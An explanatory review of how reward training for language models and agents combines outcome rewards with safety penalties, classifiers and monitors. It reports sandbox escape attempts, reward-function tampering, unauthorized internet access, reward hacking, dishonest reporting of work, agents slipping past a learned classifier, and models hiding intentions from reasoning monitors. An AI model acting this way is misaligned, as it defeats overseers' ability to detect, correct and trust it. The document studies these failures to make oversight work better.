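In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added constraints to the training of language models on human feedback. They asked crowdworkers to compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The workers also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of fourteen categories.

Separating the questions made them easier to answer. Workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference.

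The researchers then trained two models. The reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way, and the cost model learned from both the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. The cost model's training compared each answer with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost was zero, so that unsafe answers would score above zero and safe answers below it. This fixed point, which ordinary preference models lack, meant the scores could be used both to rank answers by harmfulness and to classify each one as safe or unsafe.

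Dai and colleagues wanted every possible response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead and adjusted λ during training. This compromise gives up more with graded costs than with vetoes, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine very safe answers with a cost of −1 each and one harmful answer with a cost of 5 have an average cost of −0.4, which would satisfy a limit of zero. If each violation counts as 1 and every other answer as 0, this offsetting can't happen, although a limit above zero still allows some violations.

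After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. Between rounds, the researchers also attacked the model to find new training prompts, so these gains can't be attributed to the adjustable λ alone.

The researchers ran a more informative test by comparing the adjustable weight directly with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. At 0.5 and below, training neglected harmlessness, and at 5 and above, it neglected helpfulness. In GPT-4's judgment of the answers, weights of 1 and 2 did better but were still worse than the adjustable version.

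Safe RLHF's reward still comes from people's opinions of quality, so it isn't quite outcome reward with vetoes. It also requires developers to train three models, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out. Later researchers have changed the constraint in several ways. For example, HC-RLHF, described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

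### Constraints in group-relative training

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to the group-relative algorithm that many reasoning models use. Each cost is a yes-or-no violation, so each limit caps a violation rate. In one test, an agent crossing a grid scattered with lava had to keep its rates of stepping on lava and of running low on battery each below 1%.

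They found that the obvious way to combine the signals causes a problem. If training first computes O − λV and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a change in λ also changes the divisor. Raising the weight of one constraint therefore changes the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. Their solution is to standardize each signal separately and combine them afterwards. Writing z(·) for the advantage computed from one signal alone, a simple version is:

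A = z(O) − λz(V)

For the group with O = (1, 1, 0, 0), the honest success now has an advantage 2 points higher than the honest failures, whatever λ is. With λ = 10, the usual calculation left a gap of 0.25. Girgis and colleagues also scale the weights to sum to one, so a heavier constraint still reduces the weight on the reward. On the grid, a driving benchmark and mathematics problems, their method kept to the limits better than the alternatives and did at least as well on the tasks.

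Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty's effect entirely, not just distort the balance. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that handles text and images to decline harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. On harmful requests, the reward and the penalty depended on the same harm score, h, so the total was 1 − (1 + λ)h, where λ is the penalty's weight. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ. In these runs, λ rose as high as 4.7 with no effect on the policy, and the model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% when trained with no limit on harm.

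Han also found that reviewer errors can distort λ. The rule that adjusts λ compares the limit ε with the reviewer's reported violation rate. If the reviewer overstates the true rate by b, training settles at a true rate of ε − b, if it settles at all. Han set limits of 10% for both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The automatic scorer flagged 18% of a sample as refusals when the labelled rate was 2%. This made b 16 percentage points and the target −6%, which no policy could reach. The penalty for refusing kept growing even though the model rarely refused, which worked against the penalty for harm.

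Correcting the scores against a few hundred labelled responses solved this. Averaged over three runs with separately standardized signals, harmful answers fell to 4.8%, compared with 7.6% using the uncorrected scores. The model still refused few harmless requests. Han's basic reward also came from the scorer, so the experiment tests how well a constraint works but not how it would interact with an automatic check of results.

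A fixed penalty could match the limit, but only at the right weight. In one run with a different scorer, λ peaked at 2 and later settled at about 1.4. Training again with λ fixed at 2 gave 8.1% harmful answers, close to the 7.6% from the original run. Fixing λ at 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as with no penalty, so the final value of λ was a poor guide to the weight needed during training.

Missed violations cause the opposite error from false alarms. If the true violation rate is v and the reviewer catches a share d of violations, the observed rate is d × v. A limit of ε on the observed rate therefore allows a true rate of ε/d. A 1% limit allows 2% if the reviewer catches half the violations, and 10% if it catches a tenth. Han tested underreporting by lowering the scores without changing their order. The penalty for harm soon fell to zero, and the model gave harmful answers to about 12%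 of the test prompts, no fewer than without a limit.

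## Does the design work when violations are easy to recognise?

Vetoes should be most likely to keep an agent within bounds when nobody could dispute what counts as a violation. Two experiments created such conditions. In *Trial without Error* (2017), people blocked actions by agents playing video games. In 2026, Li and Shi used a program to penalize commands from a language model. Each approach worked well on some tasks and failed on others, and the failures help explain why it worked where it did.

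### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

The 2017 team wanted an agent to learn without making a single catastrophic mistake. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team chose certain events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent was not allowed to move its paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where the agent controls a bird chased by a coyote, the bird was not allowed to die on the first level.

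The researchers chose only catastrophes that they called locally avoidable, meaning that an overseer could see one coming and prevent it with a single last-moment action, without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

For the first 4.5 hours of training, two of the researchers acted as the overseer, and the game ran slowly enough for a person to watch every frame. Whenever the overseer blocked an action, a safe one replaced it and the agent received a penalty. The researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold to catch as many catastrophes as possible, accepting some false alarms. The Blocker then replaced the human permanently, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

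Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

### Why the penalized agent relapsed

The comparison agent received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked its actions after the initial human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could get in a whole game, so no gain from a catastrophe could outweigh it. The Space Invaders algorithm capped every reward and penalty at 1, which made such a large penalty impossible. The agent's catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped.

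The researchers traced the relapses in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while training on something else. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops receiving penalties for entering it, but training on the rest of the game continues to change the network and can undo what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. At the upper end, the agent would soon enter the zone again and have to relearn to avoid it.

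To rule out simple randomness, the researchers measured how many catastrophes per episode the Pong agent attempted under different conditions:

| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while learning continued. Switching off learning reduced the rate in both cases.

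These figures come from the agent with a Blocker, so that agent was forgetting too. It still attempted a catastrophe about once in a hundred episodes, and the Blocker stopped it each time. The headline result of zero catastrophes therefore describes the agent and the Blocker together. The policy alone was never completely safe, so removing the Blocker after training would have been a mistake.

### How the agent fooled the classifier

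In Road Runner, unlike the other two games, dying can increase the agent's score. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent replays part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the harder second level. Reinforcement learning agents often discover this trick.

An early version of the Blocker prevented the agent's usual way of getting itself killed, and deaths stayed rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The agent looked different in that position from anything in the Blocker's training data, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to recognize the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

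The agent didn't need to know the Blocker existed. It tried many ways of dying as it explored at random, and training reinforced the ones that got past the Blocker and earned points. The researchers describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a classifier fail.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and trained the Blocker again. The new version cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is the figure in their main result. The fix was quick, but it required someone to notice the rising death rate. A simple counter records every death in Road Runner, whereas a reviewer's misses in other settings may leave no such record.

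### The cost of human attention

The researchers estimated the overseer's time, C, with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of example catastrophes the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, for a total of about 4.4 hours of human time.

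The total was this low only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes very often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. A safer starting model makes a reviewer harder to train, at least if the examples come only from the model's own behaviour.

Harder games require more human oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a large building, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge. The researchers estimated that overseeing this would take a person at least a year and concluded that their method would not scale. They suggested letting agents look for catastrophes early and calling the human only in unfamiliar situations.

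In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the human's work by having the agent plan ahead with a learned model of its surroundings. A human blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps in two small grid worlds before a classifier took over. The agent entered a forbidden square 7 times in one world and 22 times in the other, compared with 54 and 157 times for an agent that had a classifier but did not plan. The 22 entries in the second world happened during training even though the classifier had caught every unsafe move in a held-out test.

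*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that asks a human mentor for guidance only in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions, the agent provably performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs less help over time, even when some errors are irreparable.

Human intervention remains common in robotics. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), an installer takes control when necessary, often at first and less as the robot improves. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that such systems generally still rely on the operator to watch, decide when to step in and choose the correction. It uses a second learned agent for these tasks and keeps human takeover as a backup.

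### A program that checks each command

Li and Shi save human attention by replacing the overseer with a program. Their motivating example is an agent that phones a bank to settle a billing dispute. The agent could call outside business hours or skip the bank's identity checks and still win the refund, and the outcome reward would count either call as a success. The rules on calling hours and identity checks are outcome-neutral constraints, like the rule against putting customers' names in code comments.

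The program, called a rule engine, checks each proposed action against the state of the task just before it. For example, a rule might forbid overwriting a file that the agent has not read. The engine records which files the agent has opened, and if the agent issues a command to write to a file that isn't in the record, the engine attaches a penalty to the tokens of that command. If the agent reads the file first, it receives a small credit. People chose the rules and wrote them by hand, but the engine applies them without a learned model or human judgement.

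Training then standardizes the outcome reward and the rule signal separately, as Girgis and colleagues do. *SafeDojo* uses the same separation when training robots. Li and Shi also begin with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour and phase out the rule signal once the agent reliably follows the rules.

The first tests used invented tasks in system administration and customer service, with rules such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full method solved the tasks with almost no violations. The result held for models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

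### Fewer destructive commands on TerminalBench

The more realistic test used TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types commands into a real computer system isolated in a container. The engine penalized destructive commands, such as those that delete whole directories or drop a database. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with the penalty and five times without.

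| Average over five runs | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80% without the agent doing less. It went from about one violation per productive action to one per twenty. The difference in tasks solved was well within the variation between runs.

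But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten. A model this weak may issue destructive commands mostly out of confusion, in which case giving them up would not lower its success rate. For a stronger model, deleting something might be the quickest way to pass the check, and the experiment cannot show whether the penalty would still prevent this. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist at higher success rates, but list testing this on a highly capable model as an important next step.

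They have not tested the method on live phone calls either. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls and deals with customer service on people's behalf, so his employer has a commercial interest in the result. The authors say that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their spoken direction.

### Four rules for designing a penalty

Li and Shi draw four rules from their successes and failures:

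1. **Penalize bad actions, never a lack of progress.** An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
2. **Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.** The penalty should only influence how the agent does the task.
3. **Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.** Without the credit, agents learned more slowly and less reliably.
4. **Make sure the agent can find the compliant action and cannot fake it.** Training cannot reinforce an action that the agent never tries.

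The last rule has two parts, and Li and Shi tested both. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. No agent trained on rewards alone solved the task, because none tried the necessary steps. After one demonstration, the agent solved it every time.

Li and Shi also tested whether a learned model could do the checking, by replacing the rule engine with a critic that was a copy of the agent's own model. The critic caught every violation, but about 6% of its objections were wrong. Violations stayed at about 0.94 per episode and the agent solved no tasks. With the rule engine, violations fell to 0.38 per episode and the average success rate was 33%. The spread across the three runs is what one complete success and two failures would produce, so the advantage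 in task success is less certain than the average suggests. Li and Shi attribute the critic's failure to its false alarms. If they are right, a reviewer may need to miss almost no violations and raise almost no false alarms, even when violations are easy to recognise.

### The collapse into inaction

Keeping the outcome reward guards against training a model to do nothing. With a penalty alone, every action risks a loss and none can earn a reward, so doing nothing gets the best possible score. Li and Shi saw task success fall to zero in theorem-proving runs where they penalized a 30-billion-parameter model for each proof step that produced an error.

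An outcome reward prevents the collapse only if the agent gains more reward from successes than it loses to penalties. This is least likely early in training, when successes are rare. That helps explain why Li and Shi add credits and demonstrations.

Li and Shi met the problem again on an airline customer service benchmark. General rules, such as confirming before making a change, led the agent to avoid risky actions altogether within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures did not cause this, but they did no better than the outcome reward alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which of the permitted changes the customer wanted. Li and Shi conclude that their method works well when following the rules is part of doing the task and goes wrong when the rules have nothing to do with the reward. That is hard to reconcile with their main claim, since "outcome-neutral"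 more or less means having nothing to do with the reward. The TerminalBench results show that such rules don't always lead to collapse, but a developer can't assume that penalising violations of them is safe.

Other researchers have run into the same problem. In *RLNVR* (2025), the combined penalties for repetition, lack of variety and other faults exceeded the rewards, and a language model learned to echo its prompt. The researchers had to cut the penalties by 60–75%. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports a similar problem in imitation learning. When robot policies trained only on examples of stopping, their success on permitted tasks fell to zero.

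In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) found that a partial collapse is harder to notice. The study used agents that handle email, travel and banking, and some of the text they read contained planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A program compiled from a written policy judged each action, and training taught the model to prefer successful, compliant rollouts to those with a violation. The share of rollouts with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and overall task success rose slightly.

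The average obscures a drop in success from 64.3% to zero on travel tasks that required the agent to change something, such as adding a calendar event. The agent also made far fewer legitimate payments. The safe training rollouts contained no legitimate payments, so training gave the agent little incentive to distinguish permitted payments from forbidden ones. Yu concludes that a guarded action needs to appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts. This may not be enough, since success on those travel tasks fell to zero even though the training rollouts included 25 legitimate uses of the travel calendar. In a separate airline test, a trained agent made no changes in 60 simulated conversations but still passed 31.7% of them, presumably because some customers' requests required no change.

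### When breaking the rule pays

None of the similar experiments from 2026 directly replicates Li and Shi's, but one covers the case that TerminalBench leaves open. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) designed tasks in which breaking a rule earns more than any honest strategy. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs, partly by calling an outside service. The instructions limit the number of calls, but nothing stops the agent from exceeding the limit, and extra calls let it complete more real work. A program checks the call record and subtracts 1 from the reward if the agent exceeded the limit.

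| 48 attempts per column and permission level | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the strict limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when more calls were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone nearly tripled the violations, although the 4-billion-parameter model could read the limit in its instructions. With the penalty, violations fell below their starting level. The agent trained with the penalty still used the extra calls when it had permission, as the last row shows, so it had not collapsed into inaction. It did less work under the strict limit than the agent trained without the penalty, but much of that agent's extra work was unauthorized.

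The penalty was better at preventing violations than at correcting them. When Shen added it after a model had learned to break the limits, it removed only part of the habit. Compliance carried over to some new tasks. For example, in a release process where the approval rules changed halfway through, models trained with the penalty on other tasks finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those trained without it.

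Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a similar model to use no more authority than a task needs. A program assessed each command before it ran and checked its effects afterwards. In the best of three training runs, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. On a smaller test, the other two runs reached about 86%, compared with 62% before training. Most of the best run's improvement came from solving more tasks, since the share of attempts that succeeded with excess authority fell only from 4.6% to 0.8%.

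### Conditions behind the successes

In both main experiments, the reviewer could recognise a violation from a single action and its context. The agent also had an acceptable alternative, either a safe move that replaced the blocked one or a compliant action it had seen in a demonstration. The game score or outcome reward still gave the agent a separate reason to do the task.

Breaking the rules also brought little benefit. Entering the forbidden zone in Pong gave no advantage. In Space Invaders, a player can gain by shooting a gap in its own barrier and attacking through it, but the agents didn't seem to use that strategy. On TerminalBench, the agent with more violations solved about as many tasks as the one with fewer.

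In Road Runner, violations earned the agent reward and the Blocker could miss them, and the agent found violations that it missed. Shen's agents also had an incentive to break the rule, but the program counted every call, so they could not do so undetected. A strong incentive to break a rule is therefore dangerous when the check can miss violations, but a developer can probably tolerate either problem alone.

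Neither experiment tested people's judgement of doubtful cases. The game overseers applied definitions they had chosen themselves, and the rule engine involved no human judgement during training. In the billing example, a rule engine could catch a plain command to delete customer records, but it might pass a script labelled as a clean-up of temporary files unless it checked what the script did to the database.

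## How do AI laboratories combine the two signals today?

Industry practice is closer to the program that penalised commands in Li and Shi's experiments than to the researcher who watched every frame of Pong. Large AI companies reward checkable results and penalise harmful answers and cheating. In their published training methods, the penalty almost always comes from a classifier or from a grader, a language model that scores outputs against written instructions. Many of these safety signals are scores on a scale rather than yes-or-no vetoes, and some are never applied to the rollouts that earn an outcome reward.

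### Separate prompts in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed recipe in its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, which it later expanded for *Nature*. Training had four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on thousands of worked solutions with long, readable reasoning.
2. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared each final answer with the known one or ran the code against test cases. A further reward encouraged the model to reason in one language.
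3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests.

For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a learned reward model because it expected the policy to exploit a learned model during a long training run. General requests have no answer to check, so the fourth stage needed learned reward models. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. It trained another for safety on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

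DeepSeek wrote the total reward as a sum, but each prompt used only some of its terms. The program scored answers to mathematics problems. Each general request belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and the response received only that set's score. Both signals therefore trained the same model, but no single rollout received both. If DeepSeek had trained the billing agent this way, the hidden tests would have graded the repair and no safety model would have read the command log. The agent might have carried over some caution from the safety prompts, but the probability of detecting a deletion during a coding task would have been zero.

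DeepSeek used the learned models for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. That also gave the policy less time to find harmful responses that the safety model misses.

### From written rules to a safety score

OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards applied both signals to the same response. Mu, Helyar and colleagues described the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), and OpenAI said it had used such rewards since GPT-4. The researchers wanted to rely less on human safety labels, which were expensive and became outdated whenever the policy on acceptable answers changed. Labellers also filled gaps in their instructions with their own habits. For example, some preferred answers that referred users with thoughts of self-harm to a US hotline, which would not help someone in another country.

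The method begins with short statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". People write these statements, along with rules about which combinations are best for each kind of request. A refusal to help with a serious crime should include a brief apology and no lecture, for example. A grader then estimates the probability φ that each statement is true of a response, and training uses the total:

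R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

R_helpful comes from an ordinary preference model. The weights w play the same role as λ, but Mu and colleagues fitted them instead of guessing. They generated example responses whose correct order followed from the rules, then chose weights so that the total reward put the responses in that order. In their tests, the method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety feedback. People labelled only about 500 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

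OpenAI changed the combination for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), argued that training a model to either comply or refuse works badly when a question has both innocent and harmful uses. The model has to guess the user's intentions, and a wrong guess produces either a harmful answer or a useless refusal. They judged the answer instead. One grader gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, another gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

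R = h × s

A serious violation gets a safety score of 0, a fully acceptable answer gets 1, and a borderline answer gets a score in between. An answer can also earn helpfulness credit by declining a request and offering a safe alternative. The invented scores below, for a question about toxic gases from household cleaning products, show how multiplying the two scores differs from adding them.

| Answer | h | s | h × s | h + s |
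|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains which products not to mix | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Adds details that could help someone make the gas | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Gives clear instructions for making it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gives muddled instructions for making it | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Adding the two scores gives clear instructions for making the gas a higher reward than muddled ones, so training would reward skill at causing harm. Multiplying them gives both answers zero. If s could only be 0 or 1, the product would be the gate from the earlier analysis, with a helpfulness score in place of the test result. Intermediate values of s make the gate less strict, so a very helpful borderline answer can score higher than a bare refusal.

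The billing agent earns no reward for admitting that its repair failed, whereas a model trained with safe-completions can earn reward for a good refusal. That removes some of the incentive to break the rules when a request has no acceptable full answer. But the helpfulness score comes from a grader's judgment rather than an outcome check.

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a similar mixture of checkable rewards and rewards from models. For safety, Google combined a reward model trained on human preferences with a "critic", a model that grades responses against a written rubric.

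OpenAI has also tried rewarding good conduct directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the company's researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some for deception and reward hacking. Unlike a veto, this kind of reward trains the model toward the grader's idea of good character.

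### Cleaning the training environments

These methods were designed mainly for conversations. An agent that runs commands can also cheat on its task, and OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their training in 2026 to deal with that.

OpenAI set out its approach in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document a structured safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the proposal an aspiration and describes its guidelines as early.

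According to The Indian Express, the guidelines treat alignment training as the first line of defence, and their first recommendation is to clean the training data and environments to avoid reinforcing reward hacks. AI agents look for faults, and people add manual reviews and quality checks. Reviewers don't need to catch cheating on a test that the agent can't cheat. In the earlier model, fixing the test lowers the shortcut's pass rate q. Once q is no higher than the honest pass rate p, the shortcut has no advantage for a veto to remove.

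Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026 and reviewed the environments. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's findings, says that more than 10% of the environments in use had problems such as openings for reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. Broken tasks that no honest attempt can pass are especially dangerous, because a gate deters shortcuts on them only if the reviewer catches every one.

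Anthropic also tested what such environments do to a model by deliberately training one on 80 real environments where reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the trained model tried to escape its sandbox, the isolated system it worked in, and to alter its own reward function. It did not show comparable behaviour before this training. Because all 80 environments were faulty, the experiment does not show what happens when only 10% are.

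### Penalising the exploits that remain

For the same reason, OpenAI also recommends tuning the graders to penalise attempts to exploit or hack the test environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had already said in August that it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across tasks, and training models to be more honest about their own actions and limitations.

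Penalising rollouts that a monitor flags comes closest to outcome reward with vetoes, because a test and a safety judgement both apply to the same agent rollout. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the general procedure in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. A monitor, which may be a language model or a simple keyword detector, reads each rollout and flags undesired behaviour. Training can then subtract a penalty from the flagged rollout's reward. They warn that monitors make mistakes, and that a monitor that works well early in training may later miss reward hacking because the policy has learned to evade it.

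Anthropic had a version of this problem in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), a Spanish account, reports that the model had learned to pile up warnings and qualifications because a reward meant to encourage honesty favored them. The model also wrote comments to an imagined reviewer on tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing. Rolling back removed whatever the model had learned in those three days, which a heavier penalty from that point on might not have done.

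After its own security incidents in the summer, Anthropic added a classifier to detect attempts to escape a sandbox or reach the internet without permission. When it detects one, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the company's operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

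Ending the task matters because a block alone gives an agent no reason to stop trying. Anthropic's classifier also works as a gate, as long as the stopped rollouts stay in the training data with a score of zero. If Anthropic drops them, group-relative training will not discourage the attempts.

### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

OpenAI's third recommendation is that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts or answers. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade anyone who reads their reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, because penalising bad intentions there taught a model to hide them. DeepSeek-R1's safety model scored the reasoning, so the two companies'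 published training methods conflict on this point.

A rule like this is easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders in some training runs for recent models had been able to read the models' reasoning. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis (*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*).

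A grader catches less harm when it can't see the agent's reasoning. Suppose the billing agent writes in its reasoning that it will delete the forty records and call the script a clean-up. A grader that reads only the script and the final report may be misled by that description. OpenAI accepts some additional misses like this so that the agent's reasoning stays truthful enough to be useful to a different system that reads it.

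### Monitors outside the reward

That other system is a set of monitors that raise alarms instead of setting rewards. The first layer looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity at every token. Other models then examine the agent's reasoning and tool use, and may review the full record of a rollout. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says the monitoring now covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Help Net Security reports that it adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

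Under this division, the graders, which can change the policy, get less information than the monitors, which mostly can't. As long as a monitor's flag doesn't lower a rollout's reward, training puts no direct pressure on the policy to fool the monitor. Developers create indirect pressure if they keep changing the training until the flags stop. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks these flags across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It also acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour.

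Monitors and graders also need different settings, so a good monitor could work badly as a veto. OpenAI recommends high recall for live monitoring, meaning a high d even if it causes more false alarms. A false alarm from a monitor takes up some of an engineer's time. In the reward, the same mistake punishes honest work, and enough of these mistakes can teach an agent to do nothing.

### Where people make decisions

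Software, rather than a person, almost always decides whether to veto an individual rollout. People write the rules, label some of the examples that train the classifiers, review samples of the training environments and respond to alarms.

The volume of training explains much of this. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* reports that reinforcement learning for the open model Nemotron 3 Super produced about 1.2 million rollouts, with 21 automatic verifiers. At one minute each, a person would need 20,000 hours to read them all, or about ten years of full-time work, and many would take far longer than a minute. OpenAI's 2025 post on misbehaviour describes 10,000 lines of complex code as impractical for a person to review.

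People don't always do better when software picks out the suspicious cases for them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Alerts that needed human review piled up, and Xataka reports that reviewers dismissed some genuine problems as false alarms. Such mistakes weaken any scheme that penalises only what a person has confirmed. If a monitor flags 90% of violations and people confirm 80% of the correct flags, the combined detection probability is 0.72, which is below the 0.78 that a gate needed in the earlier example, even though each step looks reasonably reliable.

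Human decisions have more influence over whole training runs. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious monitoring alert is false. In September, an agent in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November post. The company has since built a control that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Anthropic kept some high-risk environments closed until someone had reviewed them by hand or updated the classifier, according to the Russian article *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей*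 (2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Until then, the company mainly uses sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet rely on the model's training to prevent harm. The September guidelines also call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes these human veto points and would add the board and technical staff. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

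OpenAI used this kind of veto on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release in September 2026. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning from the same base model. The decision protected users, but it gave the training algorithm no information about which rollouts had caused the problem.

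### What the companies have not disclosed

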